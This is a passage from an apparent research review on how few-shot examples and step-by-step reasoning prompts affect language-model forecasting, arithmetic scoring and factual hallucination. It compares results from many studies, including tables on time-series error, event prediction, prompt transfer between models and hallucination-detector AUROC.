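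This may be why an example helped many models when an explanation didn't. A model that can already predict that a heat wave will raise consumption gains little from writing that down, but an example may help by showing how the change looks in a finished forecast. Some of the gap could also come from missing information rather than poor execution. The only information in one text is that traffic usually falls on public holidays, so a model can explain the effect correctly but can't work out its size from the text. Data from a previous holiday would help with that in a way that more reasoning wouldn't.

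The more recent *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) also found that reasoning prompts are unreliable on this benchmark. With a chain-of-thought prompt, some language models did 27% to 134% worse than a specialised time-series model that was not given the text. Scores also differed about threefold between language models given the same prompting method, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of prompt.

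Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Value of Text*, combine a similar past case with reasoning about it. A reasoning model first forecasts many past cases from news summaries and numbers. It then receives the outcome of each case and writes a correction that explains its error and how to reach the right values. For a new forecast, the system finds the past case with the most similar summary and puts that case's correction in the prompt.

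The complete system did better than earlier methods on data from ten fields, such as unemployment. But it also includes a separate numerical forecaster, so its overall accuracy doesn't show how much the retrieved example contributes. Corrections written with hindsight can also mislead. If a series jumped for reasons nobody could have foreseen, a model asked to explain its error may invent a rule and then apply it to the next case.

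### Numbers with no text

Examples are less useful when they contain nothing new. In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a long list of past values and asked for the next 192. The plain prompt, taken from an earlier method, LLMTime, asks the model to continue the sequence. Their chain-of-thought prompt, TS-CoT, asks the model to first describe how it will make the forecast, in up to five sentences.

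The few-shot prompt, TS-InContext, splits the same history into solved examples, in which one stretch of values is the question and the next stretch is the answer. A prompt with three examples covers 768 past values, the same number as the longest plain prompt, so comparing the two tests the effect of arranging data as examples with the amount of data held constant.

The table gives the mean absolute error on standardised values, so lower is better.

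| Method | Past values | Electricity transformer | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 384 | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| TS-CoT | 384 | 0.282 | 0.365 | 0.195 |
| TS-InContext, one example | 384 | 0.293 | 0.330 | 0.192 |
| Plain prompt | 768 | 0.330 | 0.381 | 0.208 |
| TS-CoT | 768 | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.183 |
| TS-InContext, three examples | 768 | 0.256 | 0.323 | 0.236 |
| DLinear-S (linear model) | 384 | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
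| RLinear-S (linear model) | 384 | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

The best few-shot prompt beat the best plain prompt of any length only on exchange rates, and only by about 3%. With 768 past values, adding examples to the prompt reduced the error by 22% on the transformer data and 15% on exchange rates, but increased it by 14% on weather. The plain prompt did worse with 768 values than with fewer, so part of the improvement only offsets error that a shorter prompt would have avoided. The chain-of-thought prompt did worse than the plain prompt on all three datasets with 384 values, but better on two of them with 768.

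Most of these differences could be chance. Park and colleagues forecast only the final stretch of each dataset, which contains 7 series for the transformer, 8 for exchange rates and 21 for weather.

The two simple linear models beat every prompt on every dataset. Each calculates future values as a weighted sum of past ones. Park and colleagues trained them only on the 384 past values of each series, by sliding a window along the history and pairing each run of 96 values with the next 96. The transformer data yielded 1,351 of these pairs. In a sense, the linear models also learned from worked examples cut from the same series, but they had more than a thousand instead of three, and their training method was designed to average out the noise.

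Noise seems to cause much of GPT's difficulty with these series. On eight fairly clean series from another collection, GPT-4 had an error of 0.696, slightly lower than the 0.707 of DLinear-S, a linear model. After Park and colleagues added random noise, GPT-4's error rose to 0.733, while DLinear-S's barely changed, at 0.706. A language model shown a few noisy examples may treat random fluctuations as part of the pattern.

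### Records of political events

Researchers also forecast events stored as records with a subject, a relation, an object and a date, such as "Tesla, cooperate, Australia" on a certain day. The task is to fill in a missing part of a future record, such as what Tesla will do to Australia. This task has far more possible answers than a yes-or-no question, but it also has tens of thousands of past records to learn from.

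An early system of this kind was LAMP, which Shi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Improve Event Prediction by Few-Shot Abductive Reasoning*, built with models such as GPT-3.5. Abductive reasoning means working backwards from an effect to its likely causes. LAMP works in four steps:

1. A conventional statistical model, trained on past events, proposes a list of candidate events.
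2. The language model treats each candidate as if it had happened, and suggests causes for it.
3. A search finds the real past events that are most similar to those suggested causes.
4. A separately trained model ranks the candidates by how well the real events support them.

For political events, the prompt in the second step contains ten expert-annotated examples. One starts from a German appeal about a green project in April 2022 and lists earlier events that might have led to it, including a report that Europe was determined to ban Russian energy exports. The language model never makes the forecast itself, and an invented cause has limited effect on the forecast because only real events reach the final step.

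Shi and colleagues tested LAMP on events in G20 countries from July 2022, after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. In predicting both the action and its target, the right answer ranked about 40th on average in the statistical model's list and about 20th after LAMP reordered it. These averages exclude cases where the right answer wasn't on the list.

The language model's suggestions mattered. Shi and colleagues replaced them with simpler ways of choosing past events, such as taking the most recent events, the most recent with the same target, or those with the most similar wording. All of these did significantly worse.

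The choice of examples mattered much less. Randomly replacing half of the ten had only a slight effect. More examples gave better results, but LAMP beat the statistical model even with none. The examples mentioned 30 of the 2,279 people, organisations and countries in the data, while the model suggested causes involving more than 800 of them. So the examples probably helped by showing what a useful cause looks like. The facts came from the search and from what the model already knew.

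Ahrabian, Boxer and Pujara (2026), in *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting*, gave nine fairly small models a list of earlier events in the prompt and asked what kind of event would take place between certain participants on a later date. Each earlier event serves as a worked example because its record has the same form as the question, with the answer filled in. They also tested a simple rule that uses no language model and predicts the most frequent kind of event in the list.

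The most useful comparison is between lists of the latest events of any kind and lists of the latest events that share a participant with the question, because the format stays the same and only the relevance of the data changes.

| Forecaster | Accuracy with any recent events | Accuracy with events sharing a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency rule | 26.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen 4B, ordinary version | 23.4% | 36.3% |
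| Qwen 4B, reasoning version | 29.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 8B, ordinary version | 20.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen 8B, reasoning version | 29.3% | 38.9% |

Relevant records helped all nine models, and the reasoning versions of Qwen did better than the ordinary ones. But with relevant records, even the best model was less accurate than the frequency rule, which beat every model under six of the eight methods of choosing records that Ahrabian and colleagues tried. None of the models had more than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

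Ahrabian and colleagues then shuffled the participants' names throughout the data, so that one country's history might appear under another's name. With records that shared a participant, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.1 points. The models were evidently using patterns in the records rather than knowledge of the countries or memorized events.

Choosing more similar records helped only up to a point. When the records also had to match the question's location and context, the frequency rule's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 40.2%, perhaps because too few recent records were left.

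### Why three generic examples offer little on an election or a bankruptcy

The evidence is strongest that examples help by supplying relevant data, because the comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues changed the relevance of the examples and kept the format fixed. Demonstrating a method probably explains much of the gain on numerical series with text, but the strongest models needed little demonstration. LAMP also worked without examples, which suggests that a clear instruction can often convey a method just as well. The evidence that format alone helps is weak, because arranging the same numbers as examples gave mixed results and none of these experiments tested an unrelated example in the right format.

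The three examples that Schoenegger and colleagues used didn't improve the forecasts. This isn't surprising, because the examples had no known outcomes and could demonstrate little more than a style of answer.

Better examples would still run into the problem that three outcomes carry very little information about a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a company belongs to a group with a yearly bankruptcy rate of either 5% or 15%, and considers the two equally likely. The forecast is therefore 10%. The prompt then adds three companies from the same group, all of which survived. The chance of that is $0.95^3 = 0.857$ if the rate is 5% and $0.85^3 = 0.614$ if it is 15%. The probability that the lower rate is correct becomes

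$$\frac{0.857}{0.857+0.614}\approx 0.58,$$

and the forecast falls from 10% to about 9.2%. Averaged over everything that could have happened to the three companies, the expected improvement in the Brier score is about 0.0002. That is around a fiftieth of the small gain that chain-of-thought prompts seemed to bring, and this calculation assumes that the examples are perfectly relevant and the model uses them perfectly.

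A single example can help much more in the heat-wave task because the outcome follows almost directly from the text. One case is enough to show a rule that nearly always holds, but a rule that holds 10% of the time takes many cases to detect. If the prompt instead reported that 5 of 100 companies in the group had gone bankrupt, the evidence would favour the lower rate by about 160 to 1.

For a bankruptcy question, it therefore seems better to look at many companies with similar debts and put the share that went bankrupt in the prompt. For an election, the prompt would include how often candidates with a similar polling lead at the same stage won. A short program can do the counting, and the success of the frequency rule suggests that it may do so more reliably than a small language model reading the cases.

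## Do gains found on one model carry over to another?

Gains on one model often don't carry over to another. In the most direct test on forecasts, prompts developed for GPT-4.1 also helped two other OpenAI models, but scored below the control prompt on models from Anthropic and DeepSeek. The effect of solved examples also varies unpredictably. In one test, 16 examples raised one model's accuracy by 21 points and lowered another's by 10. Some reported differences between prompts come only from scoring programs that misread correct answers.

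### A search for better forecasting prompts

Benjamin Wilson (2025), an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, built a program that searches for better prompts automatically. It used yes-or-no questions that were still open on the site, 112 for training and 230 for testing, and gave the models recent news about each one. The search starts from a control prompt and has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, does some research online and writes 25 new prompts.
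2. The target model forecasts every training question once with each prompt.
3. Gemini alters or combines the five best prompts to make 25 more, using the reasoning behind their worst forecasts as a guide.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tried 100 prompts.

Wilson then ran the top few prompts on the test questions. This matters because the best of 100 prompts on 112 questions probably came out ahead partly by luck.

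The control prompt is itself a chain-of-thought prompt. It has the model write how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, one way it could be yes, and then a rationale and a probability. It was also a strong prompt, since the bot that won Metaculus's AI tournament in early 2025 used it with o1. The experiment therefore tests whether an elaborate reasoning prompt beats a simpler one, not whether reasoning beats an immediate answer.

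None of the questions had resolved, so Wilson scored each forecast by treating the Metaculus crowd's probability as the truth:

$$S = 100\left[c\,(\log_2 p + 1) + (1-c)\,(\log_2(1-p) + 1)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the model's forecast and $c$ is the crowd's. Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0. If the crowd says 10%, a model that also says 10% scores 53, the highest possible score on that question. A forecast of 30% scores 36, and a forecast of 90% scores about −200. Scoring against the crowd's forecast gives results immediately, removes the luck in how events turn out, and prevents outcomes from leaking into the test.

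The results on the test questions are below, with 90% confidence intervals. Perfect agreement with the crowd would have scored 38.8.

| Model | Control prompt | Best prompt in training | Second-best prompt in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −6.35 ± 7.96 | 0.40 ± 7.09 | 11.72 ± 4.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 ± 6.28 | 21.53 ± 4.02 | 19.72 ± 4.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 ± 3.90 | 16.28 ± 6.63 | 18.11 ± 3.52 |

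Only GPT-4.1 nano's gain with its second prompt is clearly larger than chance would explain. That model had a lot of room to improve, since its control forecasts were worse than saying 50% every time. GPT-4.1 gained 6.5 points, and the intervals imply a standard error of about 4.5 if the two sets of scores are independent. Comparing the prompts question by question would probably reduce the error, but even if their scores had a correlation of 0.5, reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about 470 questions. DeepSeek-R1's losses could also be due to chance.

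GPT-4.1's gain could also come from very few questions. A forecast of 95% scores −311 when the crowd's forecast is 5%, while one that matches the crowd scores 71. Correcting four such errors out of 230 forecasts would raise the average by about 6.6 points. GPT-4.1's scores varied less with the new prompts, as they would if it made fewer extreme mistakes.

### Moving the prompts to other models

Wilson then gave GPT-4.1's two best prompts, which rely heavily on arguments between opposing teams, to four other models. Both prompts beat the control on GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini but scored below it on DeepSeek-R1 and on Claude Sonnet 4, which ran without its thinking mode. Wilson tentatively concludes that a prompt carries over better to models from the same company than to models from other companies.

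The difference between ordinary and reasoning models can't explain this pattern, because o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models and only o4-mini improved. But the comparison covers only four models, and some of the differences may not be statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 is also a poor test of transfer, because it gained nothing even from prompts developed for it. That leaves Claude Sonnet 4's result as the only real evidence against transfer between companies, and Wilson didn't run the search on Claude to see whether any prompt would help it.

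Schoenegger and colleagues found that prompts had largely the same effects on o1 and o1-mini as on ordinary models, but most of those effects were close to zero, so there was little to carry over.

Harmful effects may carry over more reliably than gains. Many of the prompts that made forecasts worse in Wilson did badly again on the test questions. On a quick look, prompts with "Bayesian" in their name seemed to be among the weaker ones, which matches Study 1's result on different models and questions.

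The crowd-based score can't show whether a prompt makes a model better than the crowd. Suppose an event's true chance is 1% and the crowd's forecast is 10%. A model that correctly forecasts 1% scores 32, less than the 36 it would get for forecasting 30%. This probably mattered little for the models Wilson tested, which were far behind the crowd. It would matter more for the agents of 2026 that sometimes beat market prices, because the score would penalise them on questions where their forecasts were more accurate than the crowd's.

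### Transfer on other tasks

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of transfer in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They tuned prompts automatically for eight models and measured how many of 559 new chess puzzles each model solved. They then gave the best prompt from each of seven models to the other models. The transferred prompts raised accuracy in 31 of the 49 combinations, lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in 2.

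A prompt's gain on its own model did not reliably predict how well it transferred. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from tuning, but its prompt hurt five of the seven other models. The prompt developed for Jev 1.13, a weak model that picks from a list of legal moves, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, a larger gain than any prompt tuned for DeepSeek itself produced. Flash Lite did best with prompts made up mostly of solved examples, while Jev did best with prompts containing long written advice about chess. General advice may therefore carry over better than a particular set of examples, though two prompts are too few to establish that.

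Results from other tests range from slightly negative to fairly positive. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports results for every pairing of 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Prompts tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average and left about 90% of answers the same, so most of them had very little effect. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few made GPT-4.1 worse.

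Wilson's idea about models from one company has some support. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt tuned on a smaller "Flash" model raised the larger "Pro" model's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%. But the Flash model reached 91% with that prompt, so even within one company, much of the benefit may have been specific to the model the prompt was tuned on.

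Output format seems to transfer more easily than accuracy. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes cutting few-shot prompts down to the parts needed to make a model's output obey certain constraints. The shortened prompts usually worked on other models too, but one shortened for Qwen2.5 32B worked on none of the other five. Getting a model to produce the right kind of output is easier than making it more accurate.

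### Gains that come from reading the answer

To score a model's output, a program usually has to find the final answer in it. If the model doesn't use the format the program expects, the program marks a correct answer wrong. Solved examples then seem to improve the model's reasoning when they have only taught it the format.

Pushkin and colleagues show this most clearly, using GSM8K arithmetic problems. They extracted final answers from the same Qwen2.5 7B solutions in two ways. First, they used a program to look for a number after four hash signs, the dataset's own answer format. Second, they asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number.

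| Solved examples in prompt | Score with fixed format | Outputs the program couldn't read | Score when model restates answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

Going from 1 to 16 examples seems to improve the model's arithmetic by 78 points with the fixed format, but accuracy falls slightly with the better method. The fixed-format score is the share of readable outputs multiplied by the accuracy among them. With one example, 3.5% of outputs were readable and about 86% of those were correct, which gives 3.0%. With 16 examples, 95.4% were readable and about 85% of those were correct.

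Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar fault in widely used scoring software for GSM8K. The prompt told models to put the answer in a box, but the software took the last number in the output as the answer. Models sometimes wrote another number after the box, which lowered the scores of prompts without examples. Once Cheng and colleagues made the software use the boxed answer, the prompt without examples did best.

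Some differences between models remain after the scoring is corrected. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. A faulty program had badly understated the scores of Llama 3.3 70B. After they fixed it, that model's score (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) still fell from 0.907 with no examples to 0.635 with two. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.525 with no examples to 0.866 with two, then dropped to 0.553 with eight. Two models did best with no examples, two did best with two examples, and GPT-4o mini did best with eight. But the models could write only 20 tokens, so an answer that began with an explanation might have been cut off before it named a topic.

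The same kind of error can affect forecasts, and it probably explains the very poor score Nel reported for GPT-5.2. A few-shot prompt that made clear the number should be the chance of "yes" would have seemed to improve the model's forecasting hugely.

### Why examples can hurt

Pushkin and colleagues compared examples from the dataset with examples each model wrote itself. The last two rows show the best result for any number of examples from 1 to 16, which slightly favours the examples.

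| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Model's own worked solutions as examples | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Examples from the dataset clearly hurt Mathstral and helped Llama, but the evidence that they hurt Qwen is weaker than Pushkin and colleagues suggest. They write that Qwen reached no more than 83.4% with dataset examples, yet their table gives 87.6% with four examples and no format instruction. The drop is therefore about 1 point rather than 5, and could be due to chance.

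Mathstral's problem evidently came from the dataset's solutions rather than from having examples at all, since it did almost as well when the examples were its own solutions as it did with the step-by-step instruction. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the problem to the distraction of copying the dataset solutions' style and format. Those solutions are also quite short, so a model that imitates them may skip steps it would otherwise have written out.

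Qwen's results support the idea that copying an example's format lowers accuracy. Given one dataset example, Qwen mostly didn't follow its format and got 86.9% right. When Pushkin and colleagues also told it to use that format, it did, and its accuracy fell to 83.4%, with the answers read in the same way. Mathstral's accuracy rose slightly with the same instruction, so following a format can't be what caused Mathstral's drop in accuracy.

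Another explanation is that training data now contains so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing. Cheng and colleagues found evidence for this on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Every prompt in their experiments included an instruction to reason step by step, so the comparison isolates the effect of the examples. For fairly strong models, eight examples were usually no better than none, regardless of how the researchers chose them. Solutions written by more capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 also made little difference. Older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did improve significantly with examples.

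Cheng and colleagues then replaced half of the text in the examples with "XXX". This usually did little harm, and the largest Qwen model sometimes did slightly better. They conclude that strong models mostly ignore examples, but their own data show that this is too simple. Llama 3.1 8B got almost exactly the same score on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but the examples changed whether it was right on 183 of the 1,319 problems. It failed on 92 problems only without examples, on 91 only with them, and on another 91 both times.

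Redundancy also can't explain why examples sometimes help a strong model a lot. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested models on images of materials, mostly taken with microscopes. These are the results for 506 questions about alloys, steel and crystal defects, with new examples chosen at random for each question.

| Solved examples | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL 32B |
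|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 42.7% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 70.6% | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| 8 | 68.4% | 78.3% | 32.4% |
| 16 | 73.5% | 61.5% | 34.6% |

GPT-4o probably gained because the examples contained information it lacked. These questions use a small set of recurring labels, so an example can show what a particular alloy structure looks like. On the other 994 questions, which Lai and colleagues generated from individual figures in research papers, 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 2.6 points. Closely matched examples also helped most in time-series forecasting.

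But Qwen had the same kind of information and got worse. Claude did worse with two examples, much better with eight, and less well with sixteen than with eight. With 506 questions, these swings are far too large to be chance. None of the proposed explanations predicts them, so it seems safer to test different numbers of examples on the model in question than to rely on a general rule.

The effect of the step-by-step instruction also varies by model. On the full set of 1,500 materials questions, it left GPT-4o's score about the same but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 56.4% to 52.7% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 54.8% to 45.7%. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models without built-in reasoning on questions about quantum science, most of which required calculation. Some of the strongest models, including GPT-4.1, gained the most from the instruction, and many weak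 ones gained little. This is almost the reverse of what Cheng and colleagues found for examples. A worked example can give a weak model steps it couldn't produce itself, but an instruction to reason helps only a model that can already reason fairly well.

### Newer models and developers' advice

Examples can still help recent models when the prompt doesn't otherwise explain the task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. The models had to work out positions in a network of fruit names, with only the instruction to "complete the pattern". All three improved substantially with examples, and GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 of them. However, the researchers turned reasoning off or down and limited answers to 16 tokens, so the models had little chance to work out the rule any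 other way.

The gains are smaller on familiar tasks. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports that four examples usually improved GPT-5.2's text classification by 1% to 3%, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B often improved by more than 10%. In *TransMode-LLM* (2026), which tested predictions of how people choose to travel, examples usually helped, but not for some highly capable reasoning models. That comparison used the best number of examples for each model, which should have favoured examples.

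The chess experiments show that examples can also hurt a 2026 model's performance. Lesort and colleagues gave each model examples of puzzles it had already solved correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score rose from 26.3% to 32.4%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 31.7% to 23.2%. A second method tried many random sets of examples and never found one that improved Luna's score in training, so the drop probably wasn't due to a single bad set. Luna normally wrote about 1,500 tokens per move and Flash Lite about 14. The results may differ because the examples led Luna to reason less or differently, whereas Flash Lite had little reasoning to disrupt.

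None of these studies tested few-shot forecasting prompts on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is developers' advice about prompts in general. According to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, OpenAI told users of its early reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step" and to try a prompt without examples first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises describing the desired outcome instead of prescribing a long process, and reconsidering low and medium reasoning effort before choosing a higher setting.

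Anthropic is more favourable to examples. It recommends three to five that are varied and close to the real task, describes them as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and expects them to improve accuracy. But in *Extended thinking tips*, an older guide to its models' reasoning mode, the company warned that letting the model think in its own way might work better than showing it how.

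Both companies treat prompts as something to revise when the model changes. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, puts advice about individual models ahead of general techniques, and the company's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests checking which old instructions are still needed. A forecaster who switches models could do this by running the old prompt and a plain one on the same new questions. Comparing the old prompt's scores on the two models wouldn't be enough, because a better model can score higher even if the prompt makes its forecasts worse.

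## Do these prompts reduce hallucination in factual answers?

Step-by-step reasoning seems to help models recall facts that they have learned but can't produce immediately, so it often reduces wrong answers. The size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers score the answers, and the remaining errors are often harder to detect. There is less evidence on few-shot examples, and the results are more mixed. In the few direct comparisons, having a model check its own claims worked better than only asking it to reason step by step.

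### How the prompts might help

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash who the 10th king of Nepal was. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla, a medieval ruler, instead of Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. There are four common explanations of how a prompt could prevent a mistake like this.

Written reasoning may bring related facts into the context. For example, if a model lists a country's first nine kings, it may recall the tenth more easily. If so, reasoning should help even with simple questions, but only when the model learned the answer in training.

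Breaking a question into parts may stop the model from skipping a step. Here the parts might be which dynasty the question means, who founded it, and who succeeded the founder. *User Says*, an essay by a developer of forecasting bots, argues that smaller questions are easier to answer, so the model is less likely to invent something. If this is right, the gains should be larger on questions that require several facts.

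Visible reasoning should also make mistakes easier for other people to catch. For example, a reader can count the kings in the list and notice a missing one. Checking the list this way wouldn't make the model's answer any more accurate.

Solved examples may show the model what a good answer looks like. If the question is about a king of Nepal, an example about a king of Bhutan could show that the user means rulers of the modern state, that an answer should name its source, or that "I don't know" is acceptable. The example adds no facts about Nepal, so it should mainly affect which questions the model attempts and how much it writes.

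Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, recommend having models look up documents to fix missing knowledge, and reason step by step to fix faulty logic. If the recall explanation is right, reasoning should also fix some knowledge errors.

### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Gekhman and colleagues tested how reasoning affects factual answers by switching models' built-in reasoning on and off, rather than by using prompts. On 1,000 short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% correctly without reasoning and about 28% with it.

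They then took the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. The model correctly named Nepal's tenth king when given the facts about earlier kings, but named the seventh when given meaningless text of similar length. Across the full set of questions, the facts also helped considerably more than the meaningless text.

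Meaningless text also improved accuracy. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning and 28% with it. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no such benefit from a row of dots, so models may learn to benefit from filler when developers train them to reason. Real reasoning still did better than any amount of filler when the model had up to 100 attempts at each question.

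Reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, so the results give little support to the idea that it helps by breaking questions into parts. However, there were too few complex questions to rule out a moderate difference.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also supports the recall explanation. Built-in reasoning let models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't stored. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts it had stored and 11.3 on popular ones.

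Recalled facts can also be false. In tests by Gekhman and colleagues, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but part of the gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

### The gain depends on the scoring

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) compared a plain prompt with three reasoning prompts, none of which contained solved examples. One told the model to think step by step, and another asked which subproblems it had to solve first. (This is a different team from the Cheng and colleagues who studied arithmetic examples.)

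They scored the answers in two ways. Text matching compares the wording with a reference answer, and semantic matching compares the meaning. These are the percentages that Llama 3.1 8B got right:

| Question set | Scoring | Plain prompt | Step by step | Subproblems first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | Text | 30.3% | 35.1% | 33.6% |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | Semantic | 48.6% | 65.3% | 46.8% |
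| HaluEval | Text | 30.3% | 36.6% | 37.0% |
| HaluEval | Semantic | 39.9% | 77.4% | 38.9% |
| TriviaQA | Text | 79.4% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| TriviaQA | Semantic | 85.6% | 85.2% | 85.6% |

On PopQA, the step-by-step prompt gained 17 points with semantic matching but only 5 with text matching. On TriviaQA, it made little difference with either.

Both methods make mistakes. Text matching can reject "the UK" when the reference answer is "Britain". Semantic matching can accept a wrong answer that resembles the right one, as "born in Vienna" resembles "born in Prague". A reasoning prompt often changes the style of an answer, which could change its score under either method even if its accuracy stays the same. This may have happened on HaluEval, where the two reasoning prompts got almost the same score with text matching, but one scored twice as high as the other with semantic matching. On a sample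 of 150 answers, both methods' scores correlated only moderately with human grades (0.66 to 0.69), so neither method is clearly more reliable.

The results for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are less useful because they appear to contain a copying mistake. Its three semantic scores for reasoning on PopQA (63.15, 64.10 and 64.34) are almost identical to its text-matching scores on TriviaQA (63.16, 64.10 and 64.34).

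Reasoning prompts didn't reliably help on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama's truthfulness score stayed at about 66 with the step-by-step prompt, rose to 74 with the subproblem prompt, and fell to 53 with the third prompt. The DeepSeek model's score fell from 56 to 21 with the step-by-step prompt. A language model graded these answers, so some of the changes may reflect the answers' style rather than their truthfulness.

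Cheng and colleagues also count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so their measure can't separate invented answers from abstentions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would both have had a hallucination rate of 61.2% on that measure, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the subjects and Gemma on 58.7%.

The same problem could make a reasoning prompt look better than it is. For example, the prompt might lead a model to answer 20 questions on which it previously abstained, and to get half of them right. The measure would then show 10 fewer hallucinations, even though the model had produced 10 more.

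### The remaining errors are harder to detect

Researchers often try to detect hallucinations by looking for answers in which the model had little confidence. Cheng and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well this works. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

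On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the step-by-step prompt raised Llama's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the AUROC of its answer probabilities from 86.0 to 77.4. The 77.4 has a standard error of roughly 3.6 points because only about 27 wrong answers remained after reasoning. On MMLU, the AUROC fell from 80.0 to 76.1, a more reliable result because about 1,180 wrong answers remained.

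Some of this drop could occur even if reasoning never made the model more confident in a wrong answer, because reasoning may mostly correct the mistakes the model was unsure about and leave the confident ones. But Cheng and colleagues also found that confidence in wrong answers rose. On questions that the DeepSeek model still got wrong after reasoning, it tended to give its answers low probabilities without reasoning and high probabilities with it.

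Reasoning can still be worthwhile. On ARC-Challenge, it reduced Llama's wrong answers from about 111 to 27. Even if a detector missed all 27, it would have to catch 84 of the plain prompt's 111 wrong answers for the plain prompt to leave as few undetected. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because accuracy this high is surprising for such a small model. On PopQA with text matching, wrong answers fell only from about 70% to 65%, so worse detection could easily cancel the benefit.

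They then tested eight detection methods on factual questions and news summaries. AUROC fell in 440 of apparently 726 comparisons. The paper gives the total as 768, but its detailed tables omit one method for one model and for the news summaries. The following counts combine all models and reasoning prompts.

| Detection method | What it uses | Comparisons where AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | How the model distributes its attention over the text | 41 of 96 |
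| EigenScore | How much 15 answers to one question differ in meaning | 48 of 96 |
| Hidden score | The model's internal activity | 53 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | Whether other answers to the same question contradict it | 56 of 96 |
| Perplexity | How probable the model found its own words | 64 of 96 |
| Sharpness | How concentrated the model's internal activity is | 68 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT (prompt) | The model's judgement of whether other answers support it | 68 of 96 |
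| Verbalized certainty | The confidence that the model states | 42 of 54 |

If reasoning had no effect on detection, AUROC would fall about half the time by chance. EigenScore therefore shows no clear harm, and the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT shows only a little. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning harms methods that compare several answers less than methods that ask the model to assess itself, and these totals mostly support that. The attention score also did well, except on news summaries.

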